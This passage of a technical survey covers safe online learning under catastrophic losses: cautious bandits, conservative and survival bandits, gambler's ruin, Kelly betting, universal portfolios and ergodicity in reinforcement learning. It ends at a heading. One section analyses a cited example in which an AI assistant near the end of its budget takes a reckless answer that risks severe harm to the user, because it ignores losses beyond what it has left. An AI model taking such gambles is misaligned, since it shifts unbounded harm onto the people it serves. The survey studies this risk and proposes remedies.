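Here $\gamma(k)$ is a confidence width that shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ and is infinite before the first commit. The algorithm commits unless the inequality holds. If it holds, even an optimistic reading of the data implies that committing is harmful in that bin, so the algorithm abstains. It then collects no more data there, so it never commits in that bin again.

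With two features, a million rounds, $L=1$ and noise of variance 1, $\gamma(k)$ is about $10.6/\sqrt k$. A bin with an average reward of −12 fails the test after one commit, but a bin with an average of −1 fails only after about 123 commits. The algorithm is cautious about the boundary of the trusted region but optimistic inside it, where it keeps using the program until the test proves harm.

The largest average loss the program risks in one round is slightly more than $L\ln T$. This limit rises with the planned length of the run, from 9.2 for 10,000 rounds to 20.7 for a billion when $L=1$. A service that expects to handle more calls therefore lets the program risk a larger average loss on each one.

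### The regret bound

The bound on the expected regret is the sum of two terms. Up to a constant factor, the first is $L+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, multiplied by

$$T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}.$$

The second is $T$ times $\bar\nu(\ln T)$, where $\bar\nu(d)$ is the probability that an input lies at distance $d$ or more.

The first term comes from learning inside the trusted region. There are of order $(\ln T/w)^n$ bins. If committing in a bin loses $\mu$ on average, the learner needs of order $\sigma^2\ln T/\mu^2$ commits to establish this, losing of order $\sigma^2\ln T/\mu$ in total. The learner therefore loses the most when identifying bins that are only slightly harmful. When $\mu$ is no larger than about $w$, the learner may never identify the bin, but all such commits together lose at most of order $wT$. Smaller bins reduce this last loss but leave more bins to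 learn about, and $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$ balances the two effects.

The tail term, $T\bar\nu(\ln T)$, is the reward that the learner may miss by abstaining outside the region. For any fixed distribution, $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ goes to zero, sometimes very slowly, so the regret is sublinear. If the distance exceeds $d$ with probability $e^{-d}$, the tail term over a million rounds is 1. If that probability is $1/d$, the tail term is about 72,000, and the share of inputs outside the region falls to 1 per cent only at around $10^{43}$ rounds.

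Even without the tail term, the bound is vacuous for runs of ordinary length. The table sets the constants, including $L+\sigma^2$, to 1 and compares the first term with $T$, the maximum regret from never committing.

| Features | Bound over a million rounds | Rounds needed for the bound to fall below $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 million | 24 million |
| 2 | 83 million | about $10^{20}$ |
| 3 | 2.3 billion | about $10^{39}$ |

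With two features, the regret from never committing is at most one million over a million rounds, while the bound is 83 million. At a million decisions per second, $10^{20}$ rounds would take about three million years. The actual constants in the proof are much larger than 1 and raise the two-feature bound over a million rounds to almost 70 billion.

A tighter proof would not fix this entirely. Over a million rounds with two features, the trusted region contains about 600,000 bins, so if the inputs are spread evenly over it, each bin receives fewer than two on average. Suppose committing has a reward of $1-\|x\|$, so that the program is useful only within a distance of 1. The algorithm then loses roughly 6 million in total, mostly on its first one or two commits in each bin. An algorithm that never used the program would miss only about 1,700 in rewards. Liaw and Plaut observe that their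 algorithm ignores the evidence a commit gives about neighbouring bins, and that additional structure could improve the rate.

The simulations used one feature and up to 500,000 rounds. When inputs came from a normal distribution, both the cautious algorithm and an optimistic one based on UCB1 did well. When they came from a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean, and the reward was $1-|x|$, the optimistic algorithm had very high regret, while the cautious one learned where to commit. In 500,000 such draws, the largest input is typically in the hundreds of thousands, so a single careless commit can lose that much reward. If the program works everywhere, the cautious algorithm loses about 24,000 in rewards over the run by abstaining on the roughly 5 per cent of inputs outside the trusted region.

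### Smoothness, independence and a harmless way out

The smoothness assumption rules out catastrophes near familiar inputs. If $L$ is 1, a loss of a million can't occur within a distance of a million of a familiar input. But software often fails abruptly. The dispatch program might work on every street except one whose name it misreads, and send no ambulance there. If such a fault lies inside the trusted region, the algorithm commits until a patient dies. It then abstains in that bin, but a fault that extends over a hundred bins can cause a death in each.

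A large enough $L$ can describe a steep decline in rewards. If the loss can reach a million at a distance of 10, $L$ has to be at least about 100,000. But the radius of the trusted region doesn't depend on $L$, so the algorithm still commits at that distance. The factor $L$ in the regret bound then has the same role as $M$ in the bound for Hedge. The learner also has to know $L$ in advance, and data from ordinary days are little help in estimating how fast rewards fall on extraordinary ones.

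The safety limit of about $L\ln T$ on the average loss from one commit follows from smoothness alone, so it holds even if an adversary picks the inputs. But the regret bound requires independent inputs, both to estimate the average reward in each bin and to predict how often unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Inputs aren't independent during a week-long flood, or when a program's decisions leave the ambulances in the wrong places for the next call.

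The model also assumes that abstaining is always harmless. But a human dispatcher may be overwhelmed in the same flood that the program can't handle, and a driverless car can't simply stop steering on a motorway. In such cases, both acting and abstaining can be catastrophic.

The cap on gains has a similar weakness. If the program would save a patient whom the dispatcher would lose, the gain from using it is as large as the loss from a fatal error. The service can still scale rewards so that saving one life counts as 1, but differences in waiting time then become tiny. The asymmetry between capped gains and uncapped losses is more convincing where the existing procedure already prevents most deaths and a new one can only reduce waiting times.

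### Conservative bandits

An older approach also relies on a safe fallback, but it puts a limit on the learner's total shortfall instead of on the situations in which it may act. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any time. The current website earns an average reward of $\mu_0$ per round, and $K$ alternatives have unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. In every round $t$, the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least

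$$(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted shortfall, here 0.1.

Each round with the current website adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to a budget for experiments. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, tries the option that UCB recommends only if a pessimistic estimate of the budget stays above zero, and otherwise uses the current website. This adds regret of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. With $K=9$ alternatives, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\mu_0=0.5$, $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 180.

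The method works because a single trial can lower the budget by only a limited amount. The worst alternative has a reward of zero, so trying it once lowers the budget by $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, or 0.45. Nine rounds with the current website restore that amount. If an alternative could lose a million on average, the learner would need about 20 million rounds to build up enough budget for one trial. If the loss had no limit, the learner could never try any alternative.

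Later work keeps this structure. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes a baseline with a known, constant reward. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), in which the learner only sees which of two options someone prefers, still builds up a surplus by using a fallback. Liaw and Plaut point out that such methods need both a limit on the violation in any round and a baseline that meets the constraint with a known margin. Their model requires neither, but it needs smooth rewards and mostly familiar inputs.

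A stronger requirement is that total regret against the safe option stay below a constant. That is possible under full information, but with bandit feedback it generally means linear worst-case regret against the other options, according to *Prudent-Banker* (2026). The paper avoids this by assuming a safe baseline that chooses every option with some positive probability. This assumption is reasonable when every option is tolerable, but a baseline that uses the tenth dispatch procedure on one day in a thousand will use it about ten times in 10,000 days.

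## Learning with a budget that can run out

A run of small losses can end the process just as one enormous loss can. Suppose a private ambulance company starts with a reserve of 10 units of money. It gains 1 unit on a good day, loses 1 on a bad day, and closes for good when the reserve reaches zero. The company knows its loss range in advance, so the standard regret bounds apply, but it can still go bankrupt, which theorists call ruin.

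### The gambler's ruin formula

Let $p$ be the probability of a good day and $q=1-p$ the probability of a bad one. To find the chance of ruin, Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, first supposes that the player stops on reaching a target $N$. Let $h(b)$ be the probability of reaching $N$ before zero from a budget of $b$. The next round moves the budget to $b+1$ or $b-1$, so

$$h(b)=p\,h(b+1)+q\,h(b-1).$$

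Because $p+q=1$, we can write the left-hand side as $p\,h(b)+q\,h(b)$ and rearrange:

$$h(b+1)-h(b)=\frac qp\,\bigl(h(b)-h(b-1)\bigr).$$

Each further unit of budget improves the chance of success by $q/p$ times as much as the unit before it. Since $h(0)=0$, adding up the first $b$ improvements gives a geometric series, and the condition $h(N)=1$ fixes its scale. For $p\neq q$ the result is

$$h(b)=\frac{1-(q/p)^b}{1-(q/p)^N}.$$

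Letting $N$ grow removes the target. If $p>q$, the denominator goes to 1, so a player who starts with budget $B$ and never stops voluntarily has

$$P(\text{ruin})=\Bigl(\frac qp\Bigr)^{B}.$$

If good days are no more likely than bad ones, ruin is certain.

If 60 per cent of days are good, the company's chance of ruin is $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7 per cent. If only 51 per cent are good, it is 67 per cent. To bring the chance below one in a million, the company would need a reserve of 35 units in the first case and 346 in the second. For given odds, the chance of ruin depends on how many of the largest possible losses the reserve can cover. If each day's gain or loss were 10 units instead of 1, a single bad day could use up the reserve, and even with 60 per cent good days the chance of ruin would be 67 per cent. The formula also assumes that the stakes stay the same as the budget shrinks, so it doesn't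 apply to a gambler who always bets a fixed proportion of the budget.

Ruin usually comes early if it comes at all. At 60 per cent, the runs that end in ruin last 50 days on average, because a company that survives the first months has usually built up a large reserve. A learner that doesn't yet know its options has to experiment during those first months.

### Survival bandits

In *Open Problem*, Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019) combined the risk of ruin with bandit feedback and called the result the survival bandit problem. They asked how to define regret for it, whether guarantees for related problems still apply, and what an optimal strategy would be. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) answered much of this for rewards of −1, 0 or 1.

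Each of $K$ options has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. The learner starts with a budget $B$, chooses an option in each round, and adds the reward to the budget. The process ends after $T$ rounds, or earlier if the budget falls to zero or below. Riou and colleagues' main example is a drug trial, where the reward is a treatment's effect on one patient and an ethics committee decides beforehand how much total harm will stop the trial. The difficult case has a small budget and a long horizon, because if $B$ exceeds $T$, the budget can't run out and the problem is an ordinary bandit.

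An ordinary regret bound does not protect a learner from running out of budget. For two options that win 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the UCB1 bound of Auer and colleagues, rescaled to rewards between −1 and 1, allows a regret of about 740 over 10,000 rounds, far more than the budget of 10.

Older work on bandits with budgets mostly treats a different problem, in which every choice uses up part of a fixed budget and the learner has to use that budget well. Robert Kleinberg and Raunak Kumar allowed choices that replenish the budget and obtained logarithmic regret, but they assumed that one option is certain to replenish it. Riou and colleagues object that a drug trial rarely has such an option.

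The problem is hard because the learner cannot start again. By contrast, Akbarzadeh and Tekin (2016), in *Gambler's Ruin Bandit Problem*, study a learner that plays a separate ruin game in every round. Each game might represent one patient, for whom a doctor either continues a conservative treatment or tries surgery. A game can end in a dead end, but the next one starts afresh, so the learner can learn from its failures. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of games.

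### The price of one wrong choice

Suppose again that one option wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. A learner with budget $b$ that uses the better option from now on has a $(2/3)^b$ chance of ruin. If it first uses the worse option once, the chance becomes

$$0.4\Bigl(\frac23\Bigr)^{b+1}+0.6\Bigl(\frac23\Bigr)^{b-1}=\frac76\Bigl(\frac23\Bigr)^{b}.$$

One wrong choice therefore raises the chance of ruin by a sixth, whatever the budget. With a starting budget of 10, the chance rises from 1.73 to 2.02 per cent.

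A learner that doesn't know which option is better can't avoid this. In one of the two possible arrangements, it has at least an even chance of starting with the worse option, which adds at least 0.14 percentage points to its chance of ruin. Ruin forfeits an average reward of 0.2 in every remaining round, so the learner falls short of the comparator by about $0.0003\,T$, which is tiny per round but grows in proportion to $T$. In an ordinary bandit problem, the same mistake would add 0.4 to the shortfall only once.

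Riou and colleagues prove the general result that for every learner there are reward distributions on which some other learner earns more by an amount proportional to $T$. Expected total reward is roughly the probability of survival multiplied by the reward the learner would earn without the budget constraint. Because that unconstrained reward grows linearly with $T$, any fixed difference in the probability of survival produces a difference in expected reward that also grows linearly with $T$.

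No learner can achieve sublinear regret on every problem, so a weaker goal is Pareto-optimality. A learner is regret-wise Pareto-optimal if no other learner does at least as well on every set of distributions and strictly better on some, where performance is measured by average reward per round as $T$ grows. A ruin-wise Pareto-optimal learner meets the same condition for the probability of ruin.

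### Splitting the budget

Their lower bound on the chance of ruin uses the gambler's formula once for each option. Divide the budget into shares $B_1+\dots+B_K=B$, and let option $k$ gain 1 with probability $p_k$ and lose 1 with probability $q_k$. The bound is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\min\Bigl\{1,\Bigl(\frac{q_k}{p_k}\Bigr)^{B_k}\Bigr\}.$$

Each factor is the chance of ruin for a gambler who has only the share $B_k$ and plays only option $k$. The theorem holds for every choice of shares. If a learner's chance of ruin is below the product for some distributions, it is above the product for others.

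The proof starts from a hypothetical case in which every option loses money on average. The learner then goes broke, and each option's share is the part of the budget lost through it. Real options can produce the same run of losses by bad luck, and the probability that they do gives the bound.

A family of policies called EXPLOIT attains it. An EXPLOIT policy assigns each option a share of the budget and stops using the option once it has lost that share. The policy goes broke only if every option uses up its share. All EXPLOIT policies with the same shares have the same chance of ruin, regardless of the order in which they try the options. When the budget divides evenly among the options, one such policy uses whichever option has the highest total reward so far.

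If the learner splits a budget of 10 evenly between the two options and keeps using the one that wins 40 per cent of the time, it is certain to lose the 5 units set aside for that option. It loses the 5 units set aside for the better option with probability $(2/3)^5$, so its chance of ruin is 13.2 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent when it knew which option was better.

| Budget for option 1 / option 2 | Chance of ruin if option 1 is better | Chance of ruin if option 2 is better |
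|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 8 / 2 | 3.9% | 44% |
| 5 / 5 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 2 / 8 | 44% | 3.9% |

An even split is the best a learner can do here if it wants the same protection in both cases. Even if it knew the two percentages, but not which option had which, it couldn't get the chance of ruin below 13.2 per cent in both arrangements. If both options win 60 per cent of the time, splitting the budget doesn't raise the chance of ruin, which is again $(2/3)^5\times(2/3)^5$, or 1.7 per cent. Splitting raises it most when there are many bad options. With ten options, a budget of 10 and only one option that wins more often than it loses, at 60 per cent, the chance of ruin is 67 per cent.

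Ruin-wise Pareto-optimality is a weak criterion, as the first row of the table shows. A learner that always uses option 1 satisfies it, because any learner that sometimes uses option 2 does worse when option 2 is the bad one. But the learner that always uses option 1 is certain to go broke if option 1 is the bad one. The criterion rules out policies that are inferior in every case, but someone still has to choose the shares, and an even split is a natural choice only when nothing is known about the options.

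### Returning to abandoned options

EXPLOIT policies are too cautious once the danger has passed. Suppose one option wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, and each has a share of 5. In 13.2 per cent of runs, the better option would lose its share if the learner kept using it. The other option survives in 63 per cent of those runs, so a learner that starts with the better option switches permanently to the worse one in about 8 per cent of all runs. Even if its reserve then grows to thousands, it never tries the better option again. In these runs it earns an average of 0.1 less per round than it would with the better option, so regret is again linear.

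EXPLOIT-UCB is the version of EXPLOIT that uses UCB to choose among the options with some of their share left. Riou and colleagues fix its excessive caution by restarting it as the budget grows. Their algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, begins with the original shares. When the budget first exceeds $nB^2$, where $n$ is a parameter, it divides $nB^2$ evenly among all the options, including those it had abandoned, and runs EXPLOIT-UCB again. It does the same at $2nB^2$, $3nB^2$ and so on.

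The restarts add very little risk. If $P$ is the chance of ruin under EXPLOIT, the new algorithm's chance is at most

$$P+\frac{P^{\,nB}}{1-P^{\,nB}}.$$

In the 60–40 example with $n=1$, the second term is less than two in a billion. With $n=\ln T$, the extra risk goes to zero as $T$ grows, the average reward in surviving runs approaches that of the best option, and the algorithm is regret-wise Pareto-optimal.

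With $n=\ln T$, the first restart comes late in runs of moderate length. Over 10,000 rounds, $\ln T$ is about 9, so the first restart comes when the budget reaches about 920. At an average gain of 0.2 per round, that takes about 4,500 rounds. With $n=1$, it takes about 450. Riou and colleagues therefore suggest $n=1$ as a decent choice in practice, although the full theorem doesn't cover it.

The algorithm with $n=\ln T$ must know the horizon, and they conjecture that every regret-wise Pareto-optimal learner must know it too. When rewards of 0 are possible, the option with the best chance of survival may not have the highest mean. A good learner uses the safer option until its budget is large enough, then switches to the one with the highest mean, but how long it should wait depends on how many rounds remain.

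### Experiments

In *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021) simulated ten options with win rates spaced evenly from 45 to 55 per cent. Each of the 2,000 runs started with a budget of 10 and lasted up to 5,000 rounds. A player who always used the best option survived in 86 per cent of runs. The learning algorithms all survived far less often. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, survived in 36 per cent of runs and UCB1 in 25 per cent. UCB1 did no better than a player who always used the worst of the five options that win more often than they lose.

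Perotto and colleagues conclude that naive methods survive more often than theoretically optimal ones, but their evidence is weak. Their best naive method uses the option with the highest average, except in one round out of ten, when it picks at random. It survived in 37 per cent of runs, which differs from Thompson sampling's result by one point and could easily be due to chance. The poor result for UCB1 is much clearer. UCB1 tries every option in its early rounds, when the budget is smallest.

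The formula of Riou and colleagues implies that an EXPLOIT policy with a share of 1 for each option would survive in about 43 per cent of runs, even if the runs never ended. That is a higher survival rate than any learner had in the simulation. It is also hard to reconcile with the 31 per cent that Perotto and colleagues report for a rule that picks the option with the highest total reward, since that rule should be an EXPLOIT policy. Their program may have counted wins without subtracting losses.

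Riou and colleagues ran their own test with a budget of 9 and up to 20,000 rounds. The first of three options had the highest mean reward, 0.1. The second had a mean of 0.05 but gained a unit twice as often as it lost one, which made it the safest. The third had a negative mean reward.

| Algorithm | Runs ending in ruin |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30% |
| UCB | 10% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB | 5.5% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, $n=1$ | 8% |
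| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, $n=10$ (about $\ln T$) | 4.5% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, $n=100$ | 7.5% |

The formula predicts ruin in 6.4 per cent of runs for EXPLOIT-UCB, and almost exactly the same for the other three EXPLOIT algorithms. Each figure comes from only 200 runs, so the differences among these four are probably noise. The case of $n=100$ confirms this, because it behaved exactly like EXPLOIT-UCB and still had a different score. Its first restart requires a budget of 8,100, and the best option earns only about 2,000 over the whole run. Thompson sampling really was worse, although it had done better than UCB1 in the earlier simulation. UCB probably did better this time because it experimented more widely and so gave the safe option more early rounds.

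Other researchers have tried to reduce the risk of ruin by modifying UCB. Riou and colleagues mention a heuristic from 2022 that seems to keep this risk low in experiments. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) tests another heuristic on options that pay 1 or −1, and refers to Riou and colleagues for the theory.

### Rewards that aren't whole numbers

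With rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and a whole-number budget, the budget at ruin is exactly zero. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the last loss can take the budget up to one unit below zero. How far below zero it falls depends on the options and the learner's choices, and the chance of ruin is no longer a product of one factor per option.

Riou and colleagues can still prove a lower bound on the chance of ruin, but it has $B+1$ in place of $B$. Their generalised EXPLOIT policies have to stop using an option when less than one unit of its share of the budget is left, so that its next loss can't come out of another option's share. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are two options. One loses money on average, and for the other, each further unit of budget cuts the chance of ruin by a third. The lower bound is then 10.8 per cent, and EXPLOIT guarantees a chance of ruin of at most 19.8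 per cent. With ten options the guarantee is vacuous, because the stopping rule reduces the share that counts towards it from 1 to 0.

A constant gap like this would matter little in ordinary bandit theory. Here, every percentage point of survival is worth an amount proportional to $T$, so the gap determines which learner is better. Riou and colleagues think their lower bound is too low, and they conjecture, without proof, that EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE is regret-wise Pareto-optimal for all rewards between −1 and 1.

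### Losses larger than the budget

In these models, a ruined learner loses only its budget and its future income. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, examine what happens when a single loss can exceed the budget. Their agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly. Because its budget can't fall below zero, it ignores any part of a loss beyond what it has left, much as the owners of a limited company do.

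In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's patience, and the user leaves when it runs out. The assistant has a budget of 10 and expects one more exchange.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward after the cut-off at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

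The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the extreme one. Changing −100 to −1,000,000 wouldn't alter the last column. Raising $M$, the loss assigned to a catastrophe, therefore doesn't deter an agent that is already close to ruin. An ambulance company with 10 units left has the same incentive because it can't pay damages of 100 or of a million, though the difference matters a great deal to the injured patient.

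When many rounds remain, ruin also means losing many future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small budget then tends to put survival first, but considers only the possible gains when few rounds remain. With a large enough budget, it picks the option with the highest expected reward. The same agent can therefore be timid, risk-neutral or reckless without any change in its objective.

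Since penalties don't work near ruin, they propose rewarding a safe alternative. If asking for more detail earned more than 9 when patience is low, the assistant would do that instead. This works because asking can never produce the outcome worth −100. If every available action might lead to the catastrophe, no change to the rewards is guaranteed to prevent it. A longer planning horizon can also make the agent more careful, but it requires more computation. The analysis covers a single resource and an agent that already knows the odds, so it doesn't show how a learner would behave while it is still finding out which actions can cause a loss it could never recover from.

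## Multiplicative losses and long-run growth

The ambulance company in the ruin example gained or lost the same amount each day, however large its reserve was. Many losses are instead proportional to what is left, as when a market crash takes 40 per cent of an investor's savings. Such losses multiply from round to round, and the average result over many investors can differ greatly from what almost all of them experience.

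### The coin game

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) describes a game in which a player stakes all her wealth on a fair coin in every round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10 per cent in two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round. In a long game about half the tosses are heads, so a typical player's wealth shrinks at this rate.

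After 100 rounds, mean wealth is $1.05^{100}$ times the starting amount, about 131 times, while median wealth is $0.9^{50}$ times the starting amount, about half a per cent. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 players who started with $100 each. After 100 rounds, 86 per cent had lost money and the median player had $0.52. The mean was $22,303, well above the theoretical $13,150, because a few lucky players largely determine the mean. One player with 71 heads adds about $11,700 to the mean of all 10,000. More than half of the theoretical mean comes from players with at least 71 heads, about one player in 62,000.

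### The Kelly fraction

Suppose the player stakes only a fraction $f$ of her wealth in each round and keeps the rest in cash. Heads then multiplies her wealth by $1+0.5f$ and tails by $1-0.4f$. Expected wealth grows by a factor of $1+0.05f$ a round, which is largest when she stakes everything. For typical wealth, the relevant number is the product of one head and one tail:

$$(1+0.5f)(1-0.4f)=1+0.1f-0.2f^2 .$$

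The product's derivative, $0.1-0.4f$, is zero at $f=0.25$, where the product is 1.0125. Its square root is 1.0062, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. Gamblers call this stake the Kelly fraction, after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. If the player stakes more than half her wealth, typical wealth shrinks even though every bet has a positive expected gain.

| Share staked | Mean after 100 rounds (start = 1) | Median | Players who lose money |
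|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 31% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 86% |

### Logarithms and infinite losses

Regret is calculated from a sum of losses, so to apply it to wealth, which is multiplied by a factor each round, we take logarithms. If round $t$ multiplies the learner's wealth by $x_t$, the loss for that round is $-\ln x_t$, and the total loss is minus the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth. For a player who stakes everything, heads gives a loss of −0.41 and tails a loss of 0.51, which average to 0.05. The Kelly stake gives the lowest possible average loss, −0.006.

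The coin game still has a loss range of $\ln1.5-\ln0.6$, or 0.92, which Hedge could use as $M$. But if tails took the whole stake, a player who had staked everything would have a factor of 0 and an infinite loss. Any strategy that risks this has an infinite expected loss, however small the probability. Collins points out that a person with logarithmic utility would therefore refuse any gamble that might leave her with nothing.

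### Dividing the stake among strategies

Even so, regret can stay finite. Suppose a learner has $N$ investment strategies to choose from. She gives each an equal part of her money at the start and never moves money between them. If strategy $i$ multiplies its money by $S_i$ over the whole run, her own wealth grows by the average:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N S_i\;\ge\;\frac1N\max_i S_i .$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that her total loss exceeds the best strategy's by at most $\ln N$, which is about 2.3 for ten strategies. The bound does not depend on $M$ or $T$. It holds even if nine of the ten strategies lose everything in the first round, because a strategy with infinite loss contributes zero to the average.

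This method is Hedge with a learning rate of 1, since a strategy's weight $e^{-L}$ is proportional to the money it now holds. The ordinary proof needs the loss range to apply Hoeffding's lemma. This proof doesn't need the lemma, because the learner's loss is exactly minus the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight is multiplied. But the learner must be able to divide her stake among the strategies. If she drew one at random and put everything on it, her expected loss would be the average of the strategies' losses, which is infinite if any of them can lose everything.

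Wu and colleagues prove the same bound for forecasting. Each expert states a probability for an event, and its loss, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An expert that gave zero probability to something that happened has an infinite loss. The learner averages the forecasts, weighting each expert by the probability it gave to the whole sequence of past events, and has regret of at most $\ln N$.

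If there are infinitely many experts, Wu and colleagues replace them with a finite set that comes within $\alpha$ of every expert's forecasts. But two close forecasts can have very different log losses. If the event happens, a forecast of 0 has an infinite loss, while a forecast of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2. Wu and colleagues therefore change each forecast $g$ in the finite set to $(g+\alpha)/(1+2\alpha)$, which is never 0 or 1. This adds at most $2\alpha T$ to the regret, which is only 2 if $\alpha=1/T$.

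### Universal portfolios

In 1991 the information theorist Thomas Cover extended the idea to a continuous family of investment strategies called constant rebalanced portfolios. Each keeps a fixed share $\lambda$ of wealth in one asset and the rest in another, which requires trading after every round. The Kelly stake is an example, with 25 per cent in the coin and 75 per cent in cash. Cover's universal portfolio spreads the starting money over all values of $\lambda$ and lets each part grow.

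*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) gives a regret bound for two assets of

$$\tfrac12\ln(n+1)+\ln2$$

after $n$ rounds, with no upper limit on returns. After 10,000 rounds this is 5.3, so the learner has at least 1/200 of the wealth of the best constant portfolio. In the coin game, a player who doesn't know the odds would be at most about 850 rounds of typical growth behind one who uses the Kelly stake.

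The bound doesn't need a loss range because one can compare the two portfolios without looking at prices. *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information* (2022) describes such a portfolio as a "fund-of-funds". Imagine one fund for every possible list that names an asset for each of the $n$ rounds. In each round, the fund puts all its money into the asset on its list. Holding a constant share $\lambda$ in the first asset is equivalent to dividing the starting money among these funds, with

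$$\lambda^k(1-\lambda)^{n-k}$$

going to each fund whose list names that asset $k$ times. The universal portfolio gives each fund a weighted average of these amounts over all $\lambda$. That average is at least $1/(2\sqrt{n+1})$ times the amount from any single $\lambda$. Whatever the funds then earn, even if most of them lose everything, the learner's total wealth is at least the same fraction of the constant portfolio's.

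With three assets, the guaranteed fraction is $1/(2n+1)$, or about 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 rounds. Cover and Erik Ordentlich proved this in 1996, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) uses it to detect changes in data. In *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) state that regret of order $\ln n$ is the best possible against an adversary for the related problem of betting on numbers between 0 and 1. Their method keeps this guarantee and eventually has much smaller regret, of order $\ln\ln V$, on sequences where its wealth stays bounded while $V$, a measure of accumulated variation, keeps growing.

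Not every portfolio algorithm avoids the range assumption. *Convex optimization over a probability simplex* (2023) proves a bound of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2T\ln N}}{a}+\ln N$$

for its algorithm with $N$ assets, where $a$ is the smallest return allowed if the largest is 1. For two assets and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 197 with $a=0.6$, the value for the coin game, and about 118,000 with $a=0.001$. If an asset can lose everything, the bound is infinite.

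### Survival in place of wealth

The same mathematics applies if the learner risks its survival instead of its money. If the loss in each round is minus the logarithm of the probability of surviving that round, the total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret of at most $\ln N$ then means that the learner's probability of surviving the run is at least $1/N$ times the best strategy's.

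If one of the ten dispatch procedures has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 days without a catastrophe, the bound guarantees the learner a 9.9 per cent chance. The service could achieve this without any learning by picking a procedure at random on the first day and keeping it. No learner can guarantee more than a tenth of the best procedure's chance without further information. If nine procedures cause a catastrophe on the first day and the learner can't tell which one is safe, the learner's chance of survival is at most 10 per cent for at least one of the ten possible choices of safe procedure.

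For an investor, a regret of 2.3 is a modest setback, because typical wealth growing at the Kelly rate makes up for it in about 370 rounds. But the probability of having survived so far can never rise from one round to the next, so later success can't make up for an early risk. To guarantee 99 per cent of the best procedure's chance of survival, total regret would have to be at most 0.01.

An unequal starting division can achieve this for one procedure. If the learner gives a strategy an initial share of $w$, its regret against that strategy is at most $\ln(1/w)$. A service that gives 99 per cent to a procedure it trusts is guaranteed 99 per cent of that procedure's chance of survival, but only about 0.1 per cent of the chance offered by any of the other nine. A service without a trusted procedure could instead ask a mentor, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues on products of safety probabilities.

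### Ergodic rewards and a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns to maximise its expected total reward. The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) explains when expected total reward is a poor guide to what a single agent will experience. It defines a reward process as ergodic if two averages agree with probability 1: the average reward at any given step over infinitely many parallel runs, and the average reward per step along one infinitely long run. The coin game with everything staked is non-ergodic, because the average gain over parallel runs keeps growing while the average gain along one run goes to zero.

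Under a weaker definition, asymptotic ergodicity, the average over parallel runs only has to match the average over time within a single run in the long run. The tutorial proves that this holds for processes with finitely many states, fixed rules, and rewards that depend only on the current action and change of state. The proof also assumes that the process ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts, without cycling through them in a fixed order. Ergodicity can fail if rewards depend on earlier rewards, as in the coin game, or if the environment changes, for instance because other agents are learning too.

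In an earlier experiment, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested what PPO, a widely used algorithm, learns in the coin game. Their agent chose what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes, then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, starting from a wealth of 100. They also trained a second agent whose reward was the change in the logarithm of its wealth.

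| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first agent's median is about what a constant stake of 69 per cent would produce. In a million further runs, the first agent's mean wealth was about 48,000, higher than the second agent's mean in the table. The training had therefore roughly met its objective, although almost every run ended in heavy losses. The second agent wasn't optimal either, since a constant Kelly stake gives a median of about 50,000.

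### The delivery robot

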